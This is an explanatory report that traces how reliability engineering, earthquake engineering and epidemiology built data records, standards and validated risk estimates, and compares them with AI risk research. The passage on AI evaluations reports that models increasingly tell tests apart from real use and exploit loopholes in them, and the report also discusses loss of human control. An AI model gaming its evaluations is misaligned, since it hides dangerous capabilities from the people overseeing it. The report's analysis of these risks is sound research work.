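# How reliability engineering, seismic engineering and epidemiology became mature risk sciences, and what AI risk research still lacks

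## The three hazards and the fields that study them

Reliability engineers study why equipment fails and how to make it fail less often. Seismic engineers study why buildings fail in earthquakes and how to make such failures less common, and epidemiologists study why disease occurs in populations and how to reduce it. All three fields are now risk sciences, meaning bodies of methods and findings for estimating and reducing the risk from a class of hazards. Each began with a harm that people could see and describe but could not predict and often could not count. Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is much younger, and comparing it with the older fields can show what it has so far and what it lacks.

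### Counting harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a fault line, a virus, or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) with access to somebody's accounts. Risk combines how likely a harm is, over a stated period or amount of use, with how bad it would be. The same hazard can therefore pose very different risks. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby.

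Exposure is the amount of use, time or population over which the harm could occur. Engineers usually count it in operating hours and epidemiologists in people. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines exposure as the people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas.

A rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. Suppose a radar set fails 10 times in 1,000 hours of operation. Its owner then buys more sets of an improved model, which fail 20 times in a combined 10,000 hours. The failure rate has fallen from one per 100 hours to one per 500, but someone who saw only the two counts would conclude that the radar had got worse.

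Engineers can also use a failure rate to forecast how likely equipment is to fail. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook for designers of US military electronics, defines the average time between failures as θ = Mt/f, where M is the number of sets on test, t the length of the test and f the number of failures. Engineers now call θ the "mean time between failures", or MTBF. For the radar, θ rises from 100 hours to 500. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance that a set runs for h hours without failing is e^(−h/θ). On a 10-hour mission, the chance of at least one failure therefore falls from about 9.5 percent to about 2 percent. This is the likelihood part of the risk, and the rest depends on what happens to the crew when the radar stops.

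*A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the technical use of the word "reliability" to the years just after the First World War, when people compared the safety of one-, two- and four-engine aeroplanes by accidents per hour of flight. A simple count of accidents would have depended partly on how much each type flew.

An incident is a recorded event in which harm occurred, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. The vocabulary for AI is still unsettled. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Perset and Aranda define it in much the same way, but they use "AI hazard" for an event or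 circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which makes a near miss a kind of hazard. It is more useful to separate near misses from hazards, because a near miss happens on a particular day and can be counted, while a hazard such as a fault line is there all the time.

### Three older fields

Reliability engineering grew out of the failures of the vacuum tube, which amplified and switched signals before the transistor. During the Second World War, armed forces filled ships and aircraft with electronics of unprecedented complexity, and much of it did not work. According to Henney and colleagues, about 70 percent of the US Navy's electronic equipment was reportedly not operating properly in 1949. The Navy had to keep nine tubes in the supply line for every tube in use, and the Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from the electronics on its bombers. Tubes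 were replaced five times as often as all other components combined. Yet about a third of the tubes that technicians removed were still within their electrical limits, so some of the waste came from maintenance practices. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (2006) argues that statistics and mass production made the discipline possible and the unreliable tube prompted it, and describes a later shift of attention from single components to whole systems. A reliability engineer today estimates how often parts fail, works out how those failures affect the system, and decides where it needs a spare, a test or a stronger part. This work matters most where repair is hardest, which is why Høyland and Rausand compare equipment on the floor of the North Sea to spacecraft.

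Seismic engineering, which most of its practitioners call earthquake engineering, began as a response to building collapses. Reitherman, in *Five Major Themes in the History of Earthquake Engineering*, defines it as the application of engineering, chiefly civil engineering, to the problems of earthquakes. Early in the twentieth century, Riki Sano and Tachu Naito in Japan and Arturo Danusso in Italy developed a method that treats shaking as a steady sideways push, which let designers calculate whether a structure would withstand it. Engineers still use versions of that method, with two large additions. Making a building strong enough to resist the strongest shaking undamaged is very expensive, so they accept damage in such shaking and give buildings ductility, the capacity to deform beyond the point of damage without collapsing. They also take into account that the strongest shaking may never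 come during a building's life. Seismic engineers today consider how probable various levels of shaking are at a site, how the ground and the structure will vibrate together, and how much strength and ductility is worth paying for.

Epidemiology developed in response to epidemic deaths in the industrial cities of the nineteenth century. *Historical Evolution of Epidemiology*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recounts how the London anaesthetist John Snow tested his suspicion that cholera came from drinking water. By 1854 the Lambeth Company had moved its Thames intake upstream of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew its water downstream. Snow chose districts where both companies had customers, since households there were generally alike apart from their water, and found out who supplied each house in which someone had died. Over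 seven weeks, cholera killed 419 of the 98,862 people supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, or 4.2 per 1,000, and 80 of the 154,615 supplied by Lambeth, or 0.5 per 1,000. Death counts alone would have been misleading, because they don't account for population. The districts that Lambeth alone served had only 18 deaths, but their death rate was nearly twice that of Lambeth's customers in the shared districts. Epidemiologists have since applied the same methods to smoking, heart disease, injuries and violence. CDC's *Introduction to Epidemiology* lists their core tasks as surveillance (the continuing collection of data on disease), field investigation, research, evaluation and policy development. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Epidemiologists* puts their number in the United States at 12,800 in 2025, more than half of them in state and local government.

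### AI risk research

AI risk researchers try to estimate and reduce harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Accidents happen when a system malfunctions in ordinary use, for example by giving misleading advice, writing flawed code or taking a wrong action before anybody can step in. Misuse is deliberate, as when people use AI to commit fraud or break into computers, or seek its help with biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

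Other reports divide the hazards differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) treats accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions, and adds a group of systemic risks, such as effects on employment. The World Internet Conference report sorts the subject into five areas. Under any of these schemes, there is much more evidence about some hazards than others. The report finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Researchers who study AI-assisted fraud have cases to collect, even if nobody collects them very systematically, while those who study loss of control have to rely much more on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. It may be a mistake to expect both fields to mature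 at the same speed.

AI laboratories, government institutes, independent evaluators and universities all do this work. Laboratories test their own models, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. Governments have set up bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, as well as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Cambridge and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk.

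The companies that make the hazard therefore hold much of the knowledge about it, and they have commercial reasons to keep some of it private. Reliability engineering had a similar problem. Henney and colleagues describe about 170 engineers from tube manufacturers who advised equipment builders without pay. They worked through a military advisory group, which arranged the meetings to exclude manufacturers' bias.

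Four things helped the older fields mature. Data infrastructure means lasting arrangements for recording harms and exposure by common definitions and making the records usable. Professional bodies are organisations through which practitioners share methods, train or certify members and judge work. Standards are agreed written rules, voluntary or binding, for designing, testing, classifying or reporting. Predictive validity is how well a method's predictions match outcomes not used to build the method.

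### Fixed and changing hazards

How hard these are to acquire depends partly on whether the hazard changes. Studying earthquakes does not change them, and engineers still use a recording of ground motion from El Centro, California, in 1940. Reitherman quotes the American engineer John Freeman, who wrote in 1930 that the destructive shaking in Japan came mainly in swings of 1 to 1.5 seconds, and that leading Japanese engineers avoided it by making their buildings stiff enough to sway in about half a second. Engineers have since learned from a large stock of recordings that the opposite holds at most sites, where stiff buildings tend to take the larger forces. This correction could last because the ground's behaviour had not changed. The building stock does change, however. Materials and construction details differ from country to country, and engineers cannot simply combine one country's damage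 statistics with another's, as seismologists can with their recordings.

Pathogens evolve. The CDC lists HIV and Ebola among the agents that emerged to challenge epidemiologists, and drug-resistant tuberculosis among those that changed. Treatment itself promotes drug resistance by favouring the strains that survive it. Much epidemiological knowledge still holds, however, such as the fact that sewage in drinking water spreads cholera, as it did in 1854.

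Electronics and AI change because their makers redesign them. As early as 1956, Henney and colleagues called electronics "a new art" and contrasted it with railways, whose design and operation had become rather stable. A newly designed tube has no record, and the variety of tubes leaves less data on each type. By August 1954 a programme at Cornell University had tested about 100,000 rejected tubes, but they belonged to 461 types, a little over 200 per type on average. The tubes also came from many manufacturers and had been put to many different uses, and Henney and colleagues doubted that a straight statistical analysis by type would mean much.

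Reliability engineers found a partial way round this, because equipment often changes faster than the parts inside it. What they learn about a resistor carries over to the next radar that contains one. To estimate the reliability of a whole system from its parts, they use a rule that Høyland and Rausand credit to Robert Lusser, a mathematician whom the developers of the German V-1 missile consulted after their first ten missiles had failed. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A system of a hundred parts that are each 99 percent reliable is therefore about 37 percent reliable (0.99^100). The rule let engineers make a rough estimate for a machine that nobody had yet built.

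Engineers cannot calculate an AI model's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of separately tested parts, because developers train it as one large network whose inner workings, as Bengio and colleagues note, remain poorly understood. Companies also change the conditions in which the same model operates by giving it new tools and wider permissions. A failure rate from last year's model is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike in similar use, and someone has to check that they do.

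Researchers run evaluations before and after an AI system's release to test what it can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish these tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, a problem that did not arise in testing vacuum tubes. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Seismic engineers cannot redesign a fault line, but a developer who finds a flaw in an AI model can correct it for every user of an online service at once. The exception is a model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

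## What it means for a risk science to be mature

In this report, a risk science is mature when independent practitioners, given the same case, reach similar risk estimates by shared methods, and when they have checked those estimates against outcomes. People can also call a field mature because it reduces risk, but that is a separate achievement. For example, a developer who corrects a flaw in an AI model makes it safer, but may know no more than before about how often it will fail.

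Suppose two engineers independently estimate the chance that a certain kind of pump will fail within a year. If one says 2 percent and the other says 40 percent, the estimates depend more on the engineer than on the pump. If both say 2 percent, they may still have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Running 300 of these pumps for a year would test the estimate. About six should fail, and if 60 do, the engineers' shared method is wrong.

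A field can be mature by this definition while the hazard it studies still kills people. Safe technology, flourishing journals and professional societies, and government regulation don't make a field mature, though they are easy to mistake for maturity.

### Experts without a check

The historian and philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz wrote a chapter on "immature and ineffective fields of inquiry" in *Scientific Knowledge and its Social Problems* (1971), and Clark applied his idea to risk assessment in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (1980). In a mature science, researchers hold their theories tentatively, and independent experiments and peer review usually remove errors eventually. An immature science has few established facts and no agreed criteria of competence, so reviewers have little basis for judging a paper. Clark argued that public concern makes this worse, because recognition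 and grants go to whoever makes the first and most frightening claims, while careful sceptics risk being called corrupt or callous.

Agreement on methods is part of what makes a risk science mature. The historian Thomas Kuhn described an early stage at which researchers have no common model of what a good problem or solution looks like. *Developments in the Logic and the Sociology of Science*, an essay on what psychiatry can learn from Kuhn and the philosopher Karl Popper, describes this stage as one when "there are scientists but not yet a science". But the essay also reports critics' objection that Kuhn's account of an established science, in which researchers solve puzzles by shared rules, would fit astrology just as well.

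Clark's example of agreement without validity is the European witch hunt. From 1486 the hunters had a manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, as well as professional investigators, set procedures and the backing of the Church. Inquisitors tortured a suspect who denied being a witch until she confessed. Hardly anyone could pass this test, so two inquisitors who applied it to the same woman would normally have agreed about her. After about a century, the inquisitor Alonso Salazar reviewed the cases at Logroño in Spain. He found that most of the original accusations were false and that no case involved actual witchcraft. According to Clark, Salazar then ended the use of torture and required independent evidence, and the number of trials dropped sharply. Clark admits to being an amateur historian, and he means to provoke when he compares modern risk assessors to inquisitors. But the witch hunters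 had nearly everything that makes a profession look established, and for a century none of them seems to have checked whether the verdicts were true.

Ravetz (1994), in *Economics as an Elite Folk Science*, argues that an immature discipline may survive because it reassures the people who rely on it. It supports their view of the world and appears to guide their decisions, and its members come to judge work by how well it does this. He thought mainstream economics had gone this way, which many economists would dispute. Any field that relies on numbers is worth checking for what he calls "GIGO-science", after the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Its practitioners have to suppress the uncertainty in their inputs, because otherwise the outputs would be indeterminate. If someone multiplies five guessed probabilities, each of which could be ten times too high or too low, the product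 could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 either way, so readers should be suspicious of a published answer as precise as "3.2 in a million".

Majone (1977), in *Pitfalls of Analysis and the Analysis of Pitfalls*, suggested a different measure of maturity: how far a field recognises its common pitfalls, the plausible errors that people easily make. He was writing about systems analysis, the use of formal models to advise on policy, where analysts can seldom verify their conclusions directly. A young field can apply his measure before any outcomes are known. But Majone observed that natural scientists have less need to write about pitfalls, partly because they can test their conclusions in practice. A list of known pitfalls is therefore best regarded as a partial substitute for checking estimates against outcomes.

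### Rules before knowledge

Governments often regulate a hazard long before anybody can estimate the risk well. Damaging earthquakes in the 1930s led to seismic building rules in New Zealand, California, British India and Chile. Yet the United States had no instrument for recording strong ground motion until 1932, as Reitherman recounts, and the archive of recordings grew slowly. In 1951, Hirosi Kawasumi produced maps of the shaking to expect in Japan over 75, 100 and 200 years, an early use of probability in the field. The first codes may well have saved lives, but the engineers who wrote them had little basis for saying how often a building would experience the forces it was designed for.

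Regulators can also require tests for years without learning whether the tests work. According to Clark, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that safety testing made new drugs slow and expensive to introduce, although hardly anyone had tried to find out whether the tests caught the hazards they were meant to catch. Anyone who proposes compulsory evaluations of AI models faces the same question.

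### Questions that science cannot answer

Some estimates may never be checkable. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was low-dose radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that regulators accepted for the public at the time, should raise the rate by half a percent (0.15/30 = 0.005). Detecting this rise with 95 percent confidence would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60 percent confidence would take 195 million. The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many animals to detect.

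Another example is the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers traced the sequences of component failures that could lead to one, combined their probabilities, and estimated rates of around one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such estimates because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor can fail. Nobody could test them directly either, because that would mean something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that test could not reliably distinguish the calculated rate from one twice as high. At the calculated rate, one accident would be expected over those 10 million reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37 percent (e^(−1)). At twice that rate, the chance of seeing none would still be about 14 percent (e^(−2)).

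Science can answer other questions about the same reactor. Weinberg wrote that all experts would expect a catastrophe if every safety rod failed at the moment the turbine tripped and there were no further countermeasures. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once. A risk science can thus be mature on the consequences of an accident but not on its probability, so it makes more sense to judge a field's maturity on each question than overall.

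A letter to the journal *Minerva* in reply to Weinberg, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had grouped questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because researchers cannot now say how likely a model is to escape human control, partly because they do not understand how models work inside, and that understanding may improve. Even if it does, the probability of a catastrophe with no precedent may still be impossible to estimate.

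Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ends. Beyond that point, he wanted decisions to go through politics and adversarial proceedings such as licensing hearings, with the public taking part. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz went further, arguing that when uncertainty or the stakes are high, everyone with a stake in the issue should help judge the quality of the science itself. That may produce better decisions, but it does not supply the missing outcomes needed to check the estimates. Practitioners in a mature field can agree on which estimates they are unable to check, and say so when somebody asks for one.

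### Steam boilers

One way around an unanswerable question about risk is to reduce the hazard. Weinberg describes how the dispute over radioactive emissions from reactors faded once builders could cut them to a hundredth of the original limit or less, even though nobody had established how harmful emissions at that limit were.

Engineers and insurers had dealt with steam boilers in much the same way. Boiler explosions regularly killed people in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance against them. Because it had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, it sent inspectors to look for corrosion, cracks and faulty valves. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon introduced rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME)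 followed with a model code in 1914, which states and cities gradually adopted. Under the code, a new boiler's calculated bursting pressure had to be at least five times its working pressure. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades.

Insurers must have had some idea of their average losses to set premiums, but nobody had to work out how likely a particular boiler was to explode. The boiler code relied on a wide safety margin, which protects against weak steel, poor workmanship and ignorance alike. Weinberg describes the same habit in engineers generally. A designer who is unsure how a new alloy will behave makes the part strong enough for the worst conditions he can imagine, and engineers collect better data largely to avoid paying for that extra strength.

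Boilers therefore became safe without a mature risk science. They had some advantages, though: an explosion was terrible for the people nearby but left every other boiler running, investigators could often tell from the wreckage what had gone wrong, and new boilers were much like old ones. Some harms from AI are similar, such as faulty code that breaks one company's website. The comparison is much less reassuring for loss of control, and it is hard to say what a safety factor of five would mean for an AI model's behaviour.

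### Bank risk models

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks used far more probability theory than the boiler inspectors did. They also had long records of market prices, a profession of risk managers with its own examinations, and international rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Their best-known tool was "value at risk", the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often one in a hundred. From the late 1990s, the Basel rules let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

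The rules also required a check against outcomes. In 250 trading days, a bank's losses should exceed a one-in-a-hundred threshold two or three times. Four or fewer exceedances brought no penalty, while ten or more led supervisors to presume the model was faulty. This tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Many models passed in the calm years before 2007, but some banks then exceeded their thresholds dozens of times in a single year.

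Value at risk was only ever a statement about ordinary days, as its defenders can fairly reply, but banks and their supervisors were relying on models for much more than that. The Committee's 2004 rules for loans were meant to ensure that banks held enough capital to cover their losses in all but one year in a thousand. No bank has a thousand years of comparable records, so nobody could check whether the models achieved this, just as Weinberg could not run his thousand reactors. Earthquake hazard maps are hard to check for a similar reason. When the Committee gave a group of banks the same hypothetical portfolios some years after the crisis, the banks' models produced widely different estimates of the risk.

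The models also affected the risk they measured, whereas an inspector's method doesn't change how fast a boiler corrodes. If a bank can hold less capital against assets its model rates as safe, it has a reason to buy more of them. If many banks do the same, they may all have to sell at once.

### What each ingredient contributes

Reliability engineering, seismic engineering and epidemiology all succeeded, so their histories alone cannot show which of the four ingredients they needed. Comparing them with the cases of boilers and banks makes this easier to tell.

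A mature risk science needs some data infrastructure, because nobody can check an estimate without a record of what happened and of the exposure. But data infrastructure is not sufficient. The banks had plenty of data, but most of it came from years without a crisis like the one they were about to face.

A risk science can mature without professional bodies, though they help. It does need people who criticise one another's work. Majone (1976) argues in *Scientific and Social Aspects of Systems Analysis* that science is reliable more because of such social controls on quality than because of any individual researcher's procedures. But a formal society is only one way to organise criticism, and a society that certifies its members in an untested method may spread the method's errors.

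A mature risk science needs at least some agreed standards for measuring and reporting, usually written ones, because independent practitioners are unlikely to reach similar estimates without shared definitions and methods. Design standards, such as the boiler code, can make a technology much safer without advancing the science of its risks. Either kind of standard can also entrench a mistake. Critics say this happened with MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting failures in electronics.

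A mature risk science must, by definition, have predictive validity, but predictive validity alone is not enough. A forecaster with an excellent record and a method nobody else can use has a personal skill, which may be lost when the forecaster retires.

If this is right, a field can have data infrastructure, professional bodies and standards for a long time and still lack predictive validity, as the banks did for the losses that mattered most. If predictive validity had always arrived soon after the other three in the older fields, the claim would matter much less, because AI risk researchers could build those three and expect good predictions to follow.

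## How the three fields came to record failures and harm

Data infrastructure has five parts. A case definition specifies which events count, and a duty or incentive leads people to report them. A denominator measures exposure. A classification groups cases by type, and an owner maintains the records from year to year and publishes them.

London had records of deaths long before it had epidemiologists. From the early seventeenth century, parish clerks published weekly lists of burials, called the bills of mortality. But the clerks counted mainly Church of England burials, and nobody counted the living until the first census in 1801. Halliday (2000), in *William Farr*, notes that when the physician William Heberden tabulated the bills in the eighteenth century, his causes of death included vague entries such as "suddenly" and "killed by several accidents". Readers could see from the bills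 that an epidemic had started, but they could not work out how much more likely a Londoner was to die than a villager.

### Deaths in England and Wales

When civil registration began in 1837, local registrars started recording births, marriages and deaths whatever the family's religion, and a General Register Office in London compiled the results. William Farr, who had trained as an apothecary, was the office's "compiler of abstracts" from 1839 to 1880. Eyler (2002), in *Constructing vital statistics*, calls this a minor clerical post that Farr made much more important.

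A death is easier to define than its cause. Farr persuaded the heads of the physicians', surgeons' and apothecaries' professional bodies to write to their members, asking them to give "an authentic name of the fatal disease" in every case. He also sent registrars a list of 27 categories with definitions and local names, so that a registrar who heard "bloody flux" would enter dysentery and one who heard "looseness" would enter diarrhoea. Doctors gave the cause of death as a favour until 1874, when the law began to require them to certify it.

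The census supplied the denominator for death rates, the number of people living. Thomas Edmonds, an actuary whose articles in the *Lancet* influenced Farr, was disgusted that the 1831 census had not collected people's ages. To calculate death rates by age, he had to combine the ages of people who died between 1813 and 1830 with the ages of the living in 1821. Farr was able to use deaths and a census from the same year, 1841, for his first national life table, which gives the number of people out of an initial group still alive at each age.

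Farr worked out death rates at selected ages and filled the gaps with a rule that Benjamin Gompertz had published in 1825 and Edmonds had rediscovered, because calculating every age directly would have taken enormous labour and carried over every error in the records. Under this rule, mortality changes by a constant percentage a year within each of three periods of life. Edmonds put the change at a fall of 32.4 percent a year in infancy, a rise of 2.99 percent in the prime of life and a rise of 7.97 percent in old age. At the old-age rate, mortality doubles about every nine years (1.0797^9 ≈ 2). Farr used the death rates to derive the chance of living one more year at each age, then multiplied those chances together to get the number of survivors.

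With deaths and population both broken down by age, he could compare places and occupations fairly. Farming, for example, may have a high death rate because many farmers are old. Edmonds had also argued that a doctor who counts recoveries without regard to age has not shown that a treatment works, because older patients die more often. He thought adult women's mortality was the best measure of a district's health, since it left out the hazards of work outside the home, and he found that it was twice as high in some counties as in others. Occupational rates can also be wrong because a widow may give the registrar the best job her husband ever held, while the census recorded his last one. The rate then divides the deaths in one occupation by the number of people in another.

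Farr's records helped to correct his own mistake about cholera. He long believed that foul air spread the disease, and his figures seemed to support this because death rates fell with height above the Thames. But people in low-lying districts were also more likely to drink the dirtiest water. In 1855 he sat on a committee that considered John Snow's explanation of the outbreak around the Broad Street pump and saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Yet Snow got the addresses of the dead from Farr's office when he compared the customers of two water companies. Within about a year Farr had made a similar comparison of ten companies and begun to change his mind. In 1866 he noticed that cholera deaths were concentrated where the East London company supplied the water. The company's engineer insisted that all of it had been filtered, but two customers told Farr that they had found eels in their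 pipes.

### A common list of causes, and a slow spread

Countries could not compare their causes of death until they used the same list. In 1853 an international statistical congress asked Farr and a Geneva doctor, Marc d'Espine, to draw one up. They submitted separate lists, because Farr wanted to group many diseases by the part of the body they affected and d'Espine wanted to group them by their nature. The congress adopted a compromise of 139 headings in 1855, but few countries used it. More countries adopted a list by the Paris statistician Jacques Bertillon after 1893, and from 1900 international conferences revised it about every ten years. The World Health Organization took it over in 1948 and extended it to diseases that do not kill. It is now called the International Classification of Diseases.

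Revising the list of causes of death keeps it up to date with medicine but makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare. When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, statisticians coded one earlier year's deaths under both the old rules and the new. Influenza and pneumonia accounted for about 30 percent fewer deaths under the new rules. Without the double coding, this difference would have looked like a real fall in deaths from these diseases.

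The United States was also slow to count all its deaths, because each state controlled its own registration. In 1880 the federal census office began to accept records from places that registered deaths well enough, at first Massachusetts, New Jersey, the District of Columbia and some cities. When annual figures started in 1900, they covered ten states, the District and other cities, which together held about 40 percent of the population. A state could join this registration area once it had an adequate law and registered at least 90 percent of its deaths. Texas, the last of the 48 states, joined in 1933, almost a century after registration began in England.

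Until then, "national" death rates described a changing group of states, with the rural South badly under-represented in the early years. A rate could rise because a state with higher mortality had joined the group. Epidemiologists could correct for this by following only the original states, but this gave them no information about the others.

### Strong shaking

Seismologists had plenty of instruments by 1900, but these were designed to detect faint waves from distant earthquakes, and shaking strong enough to damage a building disabled them. Engineers particularly wanted to know how fast the ground moved back and forth, because a building sways most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. Invention & Technology's *Standing Up to Earthquakes* describes how American researchers, lacking suitable instruments, mailed thousands of postcards to Californians asking about any earthquakes and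 went to graveyards to record which way the headstones had fallen. One man sent in a drawing of the scratches his gas stove had made on the kitchen floor, which was one of their best records.

The US Coast and Geodetic Survey began installing sturdier "strong-motion" instruments in 1932. On 10 March 1933 an earthquake killed about 120 people around Long Beach, and several of the new instruments were near enough to record the first usable charts of strong ground motion. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a hydraulic platform to reproduce the recorded movements, and tested model buildings on it.

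A small set of records can also mislead, because its highest value is a poor guide to the maximum possible. If successive peaks are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one exceeds all n before it is 1/(n + 1), or one in six after five records. In 1940, the El Centro instrument recorded a peak sideways acceleration of a third of gravity, the strongest on record for many years. George Housner, an earthquake engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recalled that some people treated it as the maximum possible. According to the geologist James Slosson, engineers who designed for more "were fired or had very few jobs". Acceleration reached half of gravity in a 1966 earthquake at Parkfield, California. It reached 1.25 times gravity in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake near Los Angeles, the first acceleration above gravity on record, according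 to the timeline in the National Research Council's *Preventing Earthquake Disasters* (2003).

The San Fernando earthquake also produced several hundred records of shaking at once. Most of the instruments were in private buildings, where the Los Angeles building code had required them. Engineers could compare the shaking at the base of a building with the movement at mid-height and at the roof, and Housner said this corrected many misconceptions. One was the fifty-year-old idea that a flexible ground floor protects the storeys above. The records helped to show that such a floor can make those storeys move more, while itself taking a dangerous share of the stress.

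The earthquake records were nearly lost. Charles Thiel, then a new employee of the National Science Foundation, describes what happened in a recollection published by the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute (EERI). Housner called him the day after the earthquake to say that the federal agency in charge of the instruments had no money to collect the records before July. Thiel moved a small sum from an existing contract so that people from Caltech could fetch some of them. He then bypassed his superiors to ask for $1.5 million for field studies, and learned the next day that he had it. This is his own account, half a century later, but it suggests that little of the system was permanent.

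In 1972, California started a state programme of instruments to record earthquake shaking. It funded the programme with a levy on building permits, so the income did not depend on people remembering the last disaster. After an earthquake killed thousands of people in Kobe in 1995, Japan built a network of about 1,000 stations, roughly 20 to 25 kilometres apart.

### Inspecting the damage

A ground-motion record shows the shaking a building had to withstand, but someone still has to inspect the building to see how it performed. Thiel had read many reports on historic earthquakes and found lots of photographs of damage but few explanations of it. He wanted investigators to study undamaged buildings too. Engineers need to count these buildings to calculate a failure rate. If 50 concrete buildings in a town collapse, an engineer needs to know whether the town had 60 of them or 6,000, and how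 the ones left standing differed.

The official study of the San Fernando earthquake, published in 1973, came close to this. EERI's engineers covered hospitals, schools, tall buildings and other types, and recorded each building's damage, the earthquake forces it was designed for and its structural plans in the same format. That year EERI also began its Learning From Earthquakes programme with a one-year federal grant. Owners soon clear rubble and repair cracks, so the programme plans its investigations in advance and sends people out quickly. It has since studied about 300 earthquakes worldwide.

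The teams still cannot choose where the next earthquake will happen, but when Kobe was hit, they happened to be close by. About 40 American engineers, scientists and officials were in Osaka, 30 kilometres away, for a workshop on earthquake disasters due to open that morning. The organisers cancelled the sessions and sent the participants to Kobe.

### Failed tubes

US Navy repairmen at first reported equipment failures voluntarily. Between November 1949 and December 1950 they sent in nearly 30,000 reports on parts other than vacuum tubes, which Henney and colleagues say covered perhaps 2 to 3 percent of the failures. The equipment contained about 14 million parts, so the reported failures amounted to about 0.2 percent of parts in 13 months. Correcting for unreported failures raises the figure to between 7 and 11 percent. Over the same period the Navy issued almost two million replacement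 parts, equal to 14 percent of the parts in the equipment, though some presumably went into storage. Nobody could tell whether the reported failures were typical of the rest.

The airlines kept better records of failures. In 1948 Raymond Knight, an engineer at General Electric, was looking for customers who would pay for more reliable tubes, and found them at Aeronautical Radio (ARINC), an airline-owned company. Knight (1999), in *Oral-History:C. Raymond Knight*, recalls that ARINC distributed improved tubes and that in return the airlines logged the tubes' operating hours, let engineers measure the conditions of use and sent back every tube that failed. The armed forces had assumed that tubes broke mainly from shock and vibration, so they had bought sturdier ones. Judging by the returned tubes, heat and equipment that ran the tubes' heaters outside the rated voltage were much more important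 causes.

The joint study of more than 100,000 military tubes by ARINC and Cornell University seems to have begun in 1951, although some histories of reliability engineering date it to 1947. Henney and colleagues, who wrote while the work was still going on, date the Navy's contract with ARINC to April 1951 and the start of Cornell's programme to July. Knight also places the military work in 1951, after the airlines' success.

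ARINC collected the tubes that technicians removed at eight bases. It recorded everything known about each tube on a punched card, including the technician's reason for removing it, and sent many of the tubes to Cornell. Staff there inspected and tested each one, using X-rays or chemical analysis where necessary, and added a code for the defect to the card. The technician's opinion could then be compared with the results of the examination. Jervis (1954) reports in *Reliability of Electron Tubes in Military Applications* that only one in six removed tubes was of a kind likely to make equipment malfunction. The others had no defect or were deteriorating gradually in a way that good maintenance would have caught in time.

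The denominator of the failure rate, hours of operation, was harder to establish. Between September 1951 and March 1953 ARINC collected 45,013 tubes from bases with 489,049 sockets, or about 9 per 100 sockets in 18 months, but the socket count does not measure how long the tubes were in use. Jervis gives removal rates of 1 to 3 percent per 100 hours for ordinary versions of some receiving tubes. If those rates were typical, 9 removals per 100 sockets would correspond to only 300 to 900 hours of use, out of more than 13,000 hours in the period. The sets may have been switched off most of the time, or many removed tubes may never have reached ARINC, and the socket count is not enough to determine which.

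ARINC replaced every tube in many pieces of equipment and labeled the new ones, so that it knew the age of each tube, including those that had not failed. Leaving out the surviving tubes can make tubes seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose 100 tubes each run for up to 1,000 hours, and 10 fail after 500 hours on average. Together the tubes ran for 90 × 1,000 + 10 × 500 = 95,000 hours with 10 failures, so the mean time between failures is 9,500 hours, whereas averaging the lifetimes of only the failed tubes would give 500 hours.

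Jervis reported that technicians removed improved tubes at a third to a quarter of the rate of older ones. But Henney and colleagues wrote that by 1956, data on failures in general were probably arriving faster than anyone could digest them.

### Sharing failures between companies

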